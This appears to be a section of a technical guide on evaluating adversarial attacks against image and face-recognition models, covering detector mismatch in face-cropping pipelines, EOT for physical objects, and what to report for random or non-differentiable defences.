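Every attack succeeded when the attacker assumed the same detector that the system used. When the detectors differed, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. A tester who tried only matching detectors would learn that each system is vulnerable to an attacker who knows its detector, but not how well an attacker who guessed wrong would do.

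An attack can also become much weaker while its success rate stays high. Images made with MTCNN had an average similarity to the original of −0.58 when the system used MTCNN and 0.56 when it used Dlib, yet 96% of them still succeeded with Dlib. Each system has its own threshold for declaring a match, so the percentages are easier to compare within a column than across a row.

Croft and colleagues found that the attack tended to lose more strength when the crops overlapped less. The relationship was statistically significant, but overlap explained only about 15% of the variation in the loss. They also found that the model relied on different parts of the face when the crop changed, which may account for some of the remaining variation.

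Even a matched detector can change the result, because its crop depends on the image. The attack held the crop fixed, but its changes to the pixels also shifted the face region that the detector found. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the attacked photographs, the new region overlapped the old one by about 93%. This small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. Scoring with saved crop coordinates would miss this effect, so the scoring program should run the whole pipeline from the saved image.

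Croft and colleagues tried to make the attacks less dependent on one crop by averaging the loss over nine versions of the preprocessing at each step, five with different detectors and four with random resizing. For images made with MTCNN, LowKey's success rate against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. Its similarity with the matched detector worsened from −0.58 to −0.17, but it still succeeded every time. The detectors used in the attack came from the same software collection as those used for scoring, so these gains may not extend to a detector the attacker has never seen.

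Reusing saved images on new settings can therefore show that a defence isn't robust, but can't show that it is. Eddoubi and colleagues make the same point about their own collection. A detector that fails on it isn't robust, but one that does well may still fail against an attack designed for that detector.

### Physical objects and other varying conditions

Researchers first developed EOT for objects that might be photographed from many angles. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle from most viewpoints. The attack adjusted the colours on the turtle's surface while averaging over simulated angles, distances and lighting.

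Testing each fixed angle separately could make the classifier look more vulnerable to a physical attack than it is. Suppose one pattern fools the classifier from the front and another fools it from the side. Separate attacks would succeed at both angles, but a printed turtle can carry only one pattern, which might fail at one of them.

Fixed transforms can still help with this problem if the tester runs all 12 settings at every attack step and averages their gradients to optimise one perturbation for the whole grid. With equal weights, the average is exact for that grid and needs no random draws. At 100 steps, this takes 1.2 million gradient computations, the same as attacking the settings separately.

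The tester should then score the images at settings between the grid points and slightly outside them. If the success rate falls sharply there, the attack has fitted the grid and needs more settings. The result still covers only the kinds of change tested, so a grid of blurs and crops gives no information about glare, a dirty lens or colours that a printer can't reproduce.

### When the deployed transform is random or has no usable gradient

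Sometimes the tester can't choose the transform. For example, a website may recompress every upload as JPEG, or a certified defence may depend on random noise. Replacing JPEG with a blur, or random crops with one fixed crop, would make the test easier but measure a different system.

The fixed, differentiable version is still a useful comparison because it helps separate the effect of the transform from that of a weak attack. The table lists suggested items to report with the main result.

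| Deployed transform | Attack | Results to report as well |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | Real transform forwards, several stand-ins backwards, and one attack without gradients | Accuracy under each attack, and under an attack that ignores the transform |
| Random, differentiable | EOT with increasing numbers of draws and steps | Accuracy with known random numbers, and after repeated attempts |
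| Random, partly without usable gradients | EOT, with exact gradients where they exist and stand-ins elsewhere | The results above, and accuracy with only the differentiable transforms |
| Random, with a proof | The attack for the matching row above | Certified accuracy, its radius and the chance that a certificate is wrong |

Each row should also give the accuracy on unattacked images. For a random defence, the report should give the number of draws behind each prediction and the variation between repeated scorings of the same saved images. It should also state how many times the attacker may submit an image. A single-attempt figure would mislead anyone whose system allows retries, given what Lucas and colleagues found about repeated attempts.
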